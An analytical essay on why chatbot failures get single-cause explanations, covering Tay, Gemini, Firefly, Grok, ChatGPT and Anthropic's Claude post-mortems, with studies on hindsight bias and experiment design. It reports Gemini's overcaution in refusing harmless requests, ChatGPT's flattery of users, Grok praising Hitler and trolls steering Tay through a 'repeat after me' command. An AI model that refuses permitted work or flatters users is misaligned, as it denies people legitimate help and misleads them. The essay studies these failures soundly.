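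The objection is probably right in part. A model trained to question false premises should produce fewer articles about space bears than a base model. But ChatGPT's errors were publicly known. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) told readers that it couldn't distinguish fact from fiction. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article, found its writing more polished and coherent than its predecessors', which would make errors harder to notice without making them rarer. And even if ChatGPT erred much less often, it soon had so many users that it must have produced far more false statements than Galactica did in three days. If companies withdrew products because of the amount of false text they produced, OpenAI would have had more reason to withdraw ChatGPT than Meta had to withdraw Galactica.

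### Black Vikings from Google and Adobe

Google's explanation for Gemini mainly addressed the output. Raghavan wrote that people all over the world would use the feature, and that someone who asked for football players would probably want to see more than one ethnicity. Google tuned the feature for that reason, but the tuning did not account for history. Gemini's excessive caution would explain why it refused some harmless requests, but not why it drew Black Vikings.

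Three weeks later, Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tried similar requests on Firefly. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the 1787 Constitutional Convention, and Black Vikings. When he asked for an old white man as a comic-book character, he got one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* reported that Meta's image generator was also making historically incorrect pictures.

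Albergotti found that Adobe's customers had been complaining about the problem in Firefly since May 2023, and that one of them had attributed it to a "woke religion". Firefly had the fault for about ten months without causing a scandal. It would not appear on any list of withdrawn products, so a study that chose cases by their outcome would miss it.

Firefly also weakens the charge that Google's politics caused the pictures. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Gemini's behavior reflected an extreme left-wing culture inside Google. But Adobe had a more traditional culture, as Albergotti pointed out, and had trained Firefly on stock photographs, licensed images and works in the public domain. Similar pictures can therefore come from a company without Google's culture or data. Culture could still have influenced how strongly Google's engineers tuned the feature or whether anyone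 dared to object. It isn't needed as a general explanation, though, because an ordinary wish to avoid stereotypes produced the same result at Adobe.

OpenAI had made a similar change two years earlier. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022) reports that OpenAI announced a new technique for its image generator DALL-E 2 in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* explains that the technique applied whenever a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". Under that rule, someone who asked for a white firefighter would get one, so DALL-E 2 should have avoided one of the complaints about Gemini. But "Founding Father" and "Viking" don't specify a race either, so the rule had the same gap as Google's tuning unless OpenAI had an exception it did not mention.

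OpenAI evaluated the technique by asking users whether the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, and they were 12 times as likely to say yes after the change. This test couldn't detect a loss of historical accuracy. DALL-E 2 may have drawn Black Founding Fathers in 2022, but it caused no scandal comparable to Gemini's, perhaps because OpenAI was still previewing it to a limited number of people.

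### How much accuracy does variety cost?

Researchers have measured error rates for image generators, though not for Gemini or Firefly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, to draw participants in historical events. They made each request with and without a phrase calling for diversity. A program sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups, and the researchers checked each group against who had actually taken part.

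| Model | No added phrase | "From diverse racial groups" | A differently worded phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 65% | 57% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion | 64% | 59% | 61% |

For DALL-E 3, this means a typical picture got about four and a half of the seven groups right without the phrase and about four with it. The phrase made both models less accurate, as you would expect from Raghavan's explanation. But they were often wrong without it, so an image generator with no diversity measure would still have drawn some inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers.

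The researchers also tried a remedy in which a language model looked up the event on Wikipedia and added what it found about the people involved to the request before it went to DALL-E 3. Accuracy rose to 69% with either diversity phrase, higher than without any phrase. The method had an advantage because the researchers had also used Wikipedia to compile the correct answers. Still, the result suggests that a company can ask for variety and remain historically accurate if the system first checks whether variety makes sense.

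Google's tuning and the lack of an exception for history therefore both *probably contributed* to the absurd pictures. The experiment isolates the effect of a diversity instruction, although it used other companies' models, and Firefly's pictures support the same conclusion. The excessive caution *may have contributed* to the refusals, but the only evidence for this is Google's own account.

It is unclear whether Firefly was less faulty than Gemini. Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had switched the feature off. Albergotti chose requests that Gemini had already handled badly, so the test shows that Firefly could make the same mistakes but not how often it did. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini is not alone* reported mixed results from its own test of Firefly. The two products also failed differently, since Firefly gave Albergotti one old white man out of four, while Gemini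 had apparently refused to draw white people at all. A refusal looks more like a deliberate policy than a silly picture does, so Gemini's caution may have contributed more to the scandal than Google's explanation suggests.

### Why Google paused the feature when it did

Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to create inaccurate pictures or refuse to depict any group, so it turned off images of people until it could improve them. But the feature had been public for about three weeks by then, and Google acted in the week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Musk accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister suggested that Gemini might be breaking India's laws, as Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. No similar accusations were made against Adobe, which Albergotti observed lacked Google's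 high profile and had not become a political target.

Adobe could also say that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". That defense was harder for Google to make, because it was known for helping people find facts. Raghavan made a similar argument, describing Gemini as a tool for creativity and productivity and recommending Google Search to anyone who needed reliable information.

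The publicity probably contributed to the pause, or at least to its timing. But there would have been nothing to publicize without the pictures, and Google might have paused the feature anyway once its own staff understood the problem. Google could clarify this by disclosing when employees first saw such pictures and what they proposed to do about them. If employees had known about the pictures since the launch and Google had left the feature running, the pictures alone were not enough to make it act.

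## Why do public accounts settle on a single cause?

Naming one cause suits the companies, reporters and critics who explain a failure, and their audience tends to find it convincing. Psychologists have tested how people choose causes, but claims about the motives of companies and journalists are mostly inference.

### What makers gain

A company under criticism benefits most from blaming a cause that is outside the company, already dealt with, or unrelated to the model it sells. Microsoft blamed attackers for Tay's tweets. xAI blamed instructions it had already removed and said the model was not at fault. It had released a new model two days earlier.

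A convenient explanation can still be true, and trolls did attack Tay. Google and OpenAI also named causes inside their own systems. But every maker except Meta named something it had fixed or was promising to fix. An innocent reason for this is that companies look for causes in order to fix them.

But the choice of remedy is weak evidence about the cause. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) found that accident investigators base their recommendations partly on considerations other than causes. Parakhin admitted that Microsoft capped Bing's chats because that was the fastest remedy available. The cap reflected what Microsoft could do within days, but people could easily take it as confirmation that chat length was the problem.

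A company's explanation deserves more trust when it embarrasses the company. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by admitting that it had launched the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts.

### How newspapers and Twitter users explained Tay

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues took their 56 stories about Tay from thirteen online newspapers, six in Spanish and seven in English. Three people coded each story for cause, culprit and victims. Journalists tried to identify a culprit in almost three-quarters of the stories. A third of the stories described an organized attack, and 14% described a failure of Tay's learning code. Only 18% attributed the failure to the interaction between people and software. A third treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that users had harmed, while 12% counted the women and minorities Tay had insulted among the victims.

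The researchers concluded that the press had adopted Microsoft's view. That is plausible, especially since 21% of the stories repeated remarks from a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. But a reporter who had never read Microsoft's apology could also have found the attack by looking at 4chan. The researchers also give the sample's dates as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week of coverage, when reporters had the least time to check anything.

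Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different person, from the two weeks after the launch, and read them for recurring themes. Some users blamed people and saw Tay as a victim that had merely reflected the worst of humanity. Others blamed technology and saw Tay as a threat, comparing it to the Terminator. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfying. They did not count how many tweets fell under each theme, so their study doesn't show which view was more common.

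Both studies criticize simple explanations of Tay, yet both repeat an untested one. Neff and Nagy say they are not explaining why Tay became antisocial, but they write that its learning algorithms "replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly". Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues similarly attribute the change in Tay's messages to its "machine-learning nature".

### Blaming the nearest person

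Reporters have to choose what to put in the headline, and readers may not read much further. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines news coverage of accidents involving automated systems. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an Associated Press story began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control. For example, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important cooling tank.

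CNN's story about the crash of Air France Flight 447 had a similar structure. It explained how the pilots lost control after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. Only the second half mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that plane. A reader who stopped halfway would have learned only one of the causes. Similarly, summaries of OpenAI's second account of ChatGPT's flattery left out most of the causes it gave.

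Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system that he or she only partly controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits Tay's abusers only loosely, because they meant to do harm and were not operating the chatbot for Microsoft. It fits the unnamed xAI employee of February 2025 better, since one person's edit could reach the public only because xAI apparently required no approval.

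Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators get the blame. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake" rather than the operators. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Chatbot failures usually make the news within hours, before anyone has investigated them.

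### Critics and the causes they already worried about

Critics often see a new failure as an example of the problem they have been warning about. *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) connected Tay with an argument about responsibility for bots that Bryson had made many times before. People who already thought Google was too left-wing blamed its politics for Gemini's pictures. These two cases don't establish how common the habit is.

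Long experience with a problem can also help a critic recognize it. Zoe Quinn, the game developer whom Tay insulted, had been a target of the Gamergate harassment campaign. Neff and Nagy recount that Quinn said designers have failed if they don't ask how their product "could be used to hurt someone". Quinn had good reason to think so before Tay existed, and Tay's "repeat after me" command supports the criticism.

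### Why one factor stands out

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people call something the cause when it departs from what is normal. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody calls oxygen the cause. People would call it the cause if it leaked into a factory that was supposed to keep it out and a fire followed.

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested a version of this idea with a story about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both contributed to the shortage, but on average, participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had.

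To explain such results, *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) proposes that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. These norms include both what usually happens and what people ought to do. People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but they have no reason to imagine the assistant acting differently.

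Researchers disagree about which kind of norm matters. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma et al., 2012) discusses the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people may single out rule-breakers because breaking rules is unusual, not because it is wrong. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill et al., 2021) reports that norms also affect causal judgments about future events, not just past ones.

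If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, the cause people choose depends on the norms they know. Everyone knows that people shouldn't make a chatbot praise Hitler, so Tay's abusers stood out, but a missing test stands out only to someone who expects companies to test for misuse. Thomas, who had worked in software, blamed poor testing. Bryson thought Microsoft should have known better because "the established state of the art was of a higher standard". Both may have noticed a standing condition that most newspaper readers would have had no reason to think about.

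### Hindsight makes a cause look obvious

Once people know how something ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. In the first, students read a 150-word passage about a historical event or a patient in therapy, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff told four other groups that one of the outcomes had occurred, naming a different one to each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

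One passage was about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. English-speaking students in Jerusalem, in groups of 20, gave these average estimates:

| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the outcome | Estimate after hearing that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
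| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every comparison, the estimate was higher when students believed that the outcome had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

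Telling students to ignore the outcome didn't help much. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who hadn't been told. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they made nearly the same mistake.

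For each event, Fischhoff presented four outcomes as true, three of which had never happened, and students still found those three more likely after hearing about them. An explanation can therefore seem natural even when the event it explains didn't happen. After Grok praised Hitler, the instruction permitting "politically incorrect" claims looked like an obvious warning, but xAI later gave Grok the same permission without a similar incident.

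Hindsight can also make critics unfair to companies. It is easy to say afterwards that Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's abuse. A narrower and safer claim is that a tester would probably have found the "repeat after me" command, because a Twitter user found it on the first day without the benefit of hindsight.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), had 431 participants in Brazil. It found no reliable difference in its main comparisons and only a small one, 0.12 standard deviations, when the researchers pooled them. The two failures may report the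 same study, since their summaries share an almost identical sentence.

Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had. Hindsight probably makes public explanations seem more convincing than they should, but it is hard to say by how much.

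### Investigators find what they look for

Professional investigators have a related problem. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and found assumptions in each about how accidents happen. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several chains of events and underlying weaknesses lead to the accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organization and information. The researchers argue that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that those causes then become the specific problems to fix. They studied manuals, not finished investigations, so they did not measure how many causes investigators miss.

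People who explain chatbot failures have no manual to consult, so they may rely on their specialties. Willison, who often writes about system prompts, suspected the prompt in the Bing, ChatGPT and Grok failures. He later corrected himself about ChatGPT and Grok. Outsiders may also focus on prompts because users can sometimes extract them, whereas nobody outside the company can examine the training.

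### How Air Canada's chatbot error became an AI invention

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

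*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) has become a popular example of AI hallucination, although the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision mentions neither artificial intelligence nor hallucination. The tribunal noted that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot" and described chatbots in general as automated systems that respond to a person's input. That description fits both a language model that composes new sentences and an older program that selects answers written by staff.

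Lawyers who wrote about the decision were more specific. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the program an "AI chatbot" and contrasted the case with earlier law on "pre-programmed" tools. The law firm Manatt said in the headline of *AI Gone Wild* that the chatbot had "fabricated" the refund policy. It also wrote that the chatbot had made its suggestion "instead of directing him to the correct information", but the chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy.

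The date of the conversation gives some reason to doubt that a language model made up the policy. It took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies still used scripted chatbots for customer service. The wrong answer could have been an outdated rule or a sentence that an employee wrote badly. But businesses could already buy access to language models in 2022, so the chatbot may have used one. The airline's promise to update the chatbot doesn't show which kind it was, since a company can update either.

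How to prevent the same error depends on whether an employee wrote the chatbot's answer or a model generated it. If an employee wrote it, Air Canada needed to check its scripts against its policies, but if a model generated it, correcting that one answer would not have stopped the model from generating other false ones. Air Canada could resolve the question by disclosing which software it was using that day and where the sentence came from.

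### What a lawsuit reveals

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". A court can therefore decide who has to pay for an error without finding out what caused it.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to say little, because an admission can become evidence. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative told Moffatt by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the Civil Resolution Tribunal cited that email in its decision.

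A company can also lose money by not providing evidence. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that evidence would have hurt the airline's case and accepted Moffatt's figure. This gives companies a reason to disclose facts that affect a verdict, but the chatbot's inner workings did not affect this one.

Fear of lawsuits may contribute to short explanations, but the evidence for this is thin. The Air Canada case was a claim for C$880 in which an employee represented the airline, so it is weak evidence about large technology companies. OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards on the same day that a family sued it.

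### When one cause is good enough

A company whose chatbot is praising Hitler has to act before it has a complete explanation. Undoing the last change is often the best choice, because the chatbot behaved better before it and the company usually knows how to reverse it. Naming one cause can also be honest. If xAI's three lines contributed to Grok's behavior, xAI was right to name them, even though hostile posts and weak filters contributed too.

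Picking out whatever departs from the norm may be useful for the same reason. If a chatbot behaved well until someone added an instruction, it makes sense to check the instruction before reconsidering the whole design.

This justifies acting quickly more than it justifies explaining quickly. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of ChatGPT before it knew which part of the update had caused the problem. It could have told the public just as quickly that the update was responsible and that it did not yet know why.

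## What does an investigation that tests its causes look like?

Investigators test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the fault changes too. Anthropic did this for some of the faults that made its chatbot Claude give worse answers in 2025 and 2026. The faults didn't make Claude offensive, so they caused less of a scandal than Grok's posts, but their causes are much better documented.

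A *post-mortem* is a written account of an incident that covers what happened, why, and what will change. As evidence in a post-mortem, a company can show that the trouble began when the suspected cause appeared and ended after the fix, or that versions of the product without that cause worked normally. It can also reproduce the fault on demand or run an ablation. Timing and recovery are the easiest to show and to misread, as with the limits on Bing's chats.

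### Three faults in Claude's answers

In August 2025 a growing number of users complained that Claude had become worse, and some accused Anthropic of weakening it to save money. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models.

The earliest was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some ordinary requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that Claude processes. A routine change in how it distributed traffic made the problem much worse on 29 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so one person could get a series of poor answers while another noticed nothing.

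On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Answers to questions in English sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some of Claude's code had obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault affected how Claude chooses its next token. The software lists the most likely tokens, usually until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one at random. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list when the temperature was zero, and they wrote a patch. By August they had traced this to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the *compiler*, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, if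 one step sets the cut-off at 0.412 and another has rounded the same token's probability to 0.41, the software wrongly drops the token.

The engineers rewrote the code to fix the rounding and removed the patch, which they thought they no longer needed. But the patch had also been hiding a different error in approximate top-k, a shortcut the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, or with certain configurations of the model.

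The engineers had tested their diagnosis with a short program that, Anthropic explains, reproduced the rounding problem. They were right that rounding could make a token disappear but wrong to think that nothing else could. In Mackie's terms, they had found one combination of conditions that produced the effect and overlooked another.

| Fault | When it was active in 2025 | Models affected | Share affected |
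|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September; last fixes by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Top-k error | 25 or 26 August to 4 September; until 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

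### Why the overlap hid the causes

In the last days of August, Sonnet 4 users could run into the routing error, the corrupted output and possibly the top-k error, while Haiku 3.5 users could run into only the top-k error. No single cause would have explained all the complaints.

Complaints could also continue after a real fault was fixed. Anthropic was still misrouting requests when it corrected the TPU setting on 2 September, so Sonnet 4 users still had reason to complain. An engineer who judged the fix by the number of complaints might have concluded that the setting had been harmless.

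Anthropic expanded its public explanation as it found more. On 9 September its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved faults, apparently the routing error and the top-k error. Three days later the company added that the top-k error had also affected Opus 3. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) says the company had already reported a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4 and 4.1, probably the corrupted output.

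Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the new version, and gives it to a small group of users. None of these checks caught the faults in time. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token may not lower its test score. Rare faults also have little effect on an average. If misrouted requests had scored 20 points lower than others (an invented figure), the overall average would have fallen by 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted and by 3.2 points at the peak.

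Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially if users had not reported them. The top-k error was hard to pin down even with an example to study, because it could appear or disappear depending on whether a debugging tool was running. The company has since begun running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public, where a routing error can show up.

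### Had Anthropic weakened Claude to save money?

Anthropic wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". The best evidence for its explanation comes from two other companies that offer the same models. The routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Google's Vertex AI and peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock. The other two faults did not affect those services. Sonnet 4 could therefore work normally elsewhere while Anthropic's own customers had trouble with it, which suggests that the servers caused the trouble, not the model.

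This comparison doesn't refute the users' theory, because a company trying to save money might well start with its own servers. But saving money would not explain Thai characters in an English answer, and complaints surged on 29 August, when misrouted requests increased.

The users were partly right that efficiency was involved. A wish for speed contributed to two of the three faults, though nothing in the evidence suggests that anyone decided to make Claude worse. The corrupted output came from a setting meant to improve performance, and Anthropic used the top-k shortcut because it was faster. The company had accepted that the shortcut might be slightly wrong about very unlikely tokens, but it didn't expect the shortcut to drop the most likely one. It later switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

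The top-k error probably contributed to Haiku 3.5's bad answers. Engineers reproduced it in a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and they shared the program with the compiler team. The error may also have contributed to Sonnet 4's bad answers, but this is less certain because Anthropic could not reproduce it there. Anthropic undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

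The routing error probably contributed too, but Anthropic did not explain why the long-text servers gave worse answers. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) guessed that those servers ran a differently trained version of the model. He appreciated the details but thought users were "owed more than this". In *Anthropic*, Willison was "really glad" that the company had published so much.

### Claude Code in 2026

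Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Some angry users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic again found three overlapping causes.

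On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude thinks before answering from high to medium. In its own tests, medium had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April after people said they preferred better answers.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions where engineers were looking for it. The engineers took more than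 a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no problems. During the investigation, the company ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

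This ablation is more informative than xAI's because Anthropic gave a figure. But Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the results of the other tests. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, two runs with the same prompt will differ by 3 percentage points or more about three times in ten. With 5,000 tasks, that would happen about once in a thousand times. A company that tries many lines on many tests will also find some drops by chance. Because scores dropped in both models, chance is a less likely explanation, and the line probably contributed. Anthropic added that the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", an effect that testing one line at a time cannot fully measure.

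Anthropic also asked its models to review the faulty code changes again. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that these changes contained a fault. They would also need to know how often Opus 4.7 reports bugs in code that works to tell whether such a review would have helped in March.

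The users' theory about saving money fits the lower default setting better than it fits anything in the 2025 post-mortem. Anthropic chose that setting deliberately, and shorter thinking uses less computing. But it announced the change inside the program and let people switch back. The bug probably raised costs, because it forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored.

### OpenAI and the goblins

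Tracing a fault to training is harder. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

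The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the scores, the expected figure would be about half.

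That left unexplained the third of the mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably spread beyond Nerdy. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a model can learn to use a word from those examples even when nothing rewards the word. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

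The two rates would also have risen together if something else in training had made such words more common everywhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and the reward can only have amplified an existing habit. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the goblins, so removing them would have lowered the total even if the model had stayed the same. The reward probably contributed to the goblins in Nerdy responses and may have contributed to those in other responses.

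OpenAI could test whether the reward was the cause by training the same model with and without it. It did not report such an experiment, and it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. It has since removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data, so if a later model mentions goblins less often, that would not show which change had worked.

### Eight versions for three changes

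Engineers can send the same request to the right server and the wrong one within seconds, and repeat the comparison as often as they like. To test the effect of a reward, they have to train another model without it. If an update contains several changes that may cause a problem only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of ChatGPT's flattery, they may have to train many models.

Suppose an update adds a reward for users' ratings, greater use of memory and fresher data. Each change can be present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions. The company already has the old version, with none of the changes, and the update, with all three, so it would have to train the other six to test every combination.

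| Changes included | Flattering answers (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| None (the old version) | 10% |
| Ratings | 12% |
| Memory | 11% |
| Fresher data | 10% |
| Ratings and memory | 30% |
| Ratings and fresher data | 13% |
| Memory and fresher data | 11% |
| All three (the update) | 31% |

If the company adds one change at a time to the old version, all three look almost harmless. If it removes one at a time from the update, flattery falls to 11% without the ratings and 13% without memory, but stays at 30% without the fresher data. In this example, the ratings and memory together cause the flattery.

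Removing changes one at a time would not always reveal the causes. If ratings and memory could each cause the flattery alone, removing either would make little difference because the other would remain. The versions with only one change would then reveal both causes. A company that doesn't know whether each change could cause the flattery alone needs to test the three versions with one change removed as well as the three with only one change.

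The company could save money by training only the three versions that each have one change and comparing them with the update. In those four versions, the average share of flattering answers is 11 points higher with ratings than without them, 10 points higher with memory and 9 points higher with fresher data. Across all eight versions, the differences are 11 points for ratings, 9.5 for memory and 0.5 for fresher data. The cheaper experiment makes fresher data look almost as harmful as ratings because the only version that combines ratings with memory also has fresher data.

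Two training runs with the same recipe can also give different results. Training each version three times would produce 24 models, and an update with ten changes has 1,024 possible versions before any repeats.

The actual cost may be lower. A company can reuse the same base model and repeat only the later training. It can also experiment on a smaller model, as Meta's researchers did with BlenderBot's training data, though a larger model may react differently. OpenAI may already have some of the missing versions among the candidates it rejected for the April 2025 update, and testing those for flattery would be much cheaper than training new ones. Changing instructions requires no training, so xAI could have used the same model to test all eight combinations of the three lines it blamed.

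### What outsiders could check

| Suspected cause | Evidence from the maker | What outsiders could test | What they had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Timing; comparison with other services | The same questions on Vertex AI or Bedrock while the fault lasted | Shares of requests; why those servers did worse |
| Corrupted output | A distinctive symptom; a rollback | Saved answers with stray characters | That the TPU setting caused them |
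| Top-k error | Reproduction; a rollback | The published test code, on a suitable TPU | How many answers it spoiled |
| Shorter thinking | Internal tests; users' reactions | Both settings on the same tasks | The motive for the change |
| Deleted reasoning | Reproduction; a fix | Claude Code before and after the fix, if the old version still runs | How many sessions it affected |
| Length limit | Ablation | The quoted line, added to a prompt and removed again | The size and choice of the tests |
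| Nerdy reward | Comparison of personalities; audit of rewards | Goblin counts in their own conversations | All the training data |

Outsiders did some of this work. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, an AI director at AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions three weeks before Anthropic's post-mortem. Anthropic had not yet added the length limit, so the limit cannot explain any decline in those sessions. The company later credited users who had posted "specific, reproducible examples" with helping it find the faults.

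Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that people also discovered OpenAI had instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without those instructions. Anyone can use it to compare how often Codex mentions goblins with and without them, but this comparison tests only whether the instructions suppress the habit, not where the habit came from.

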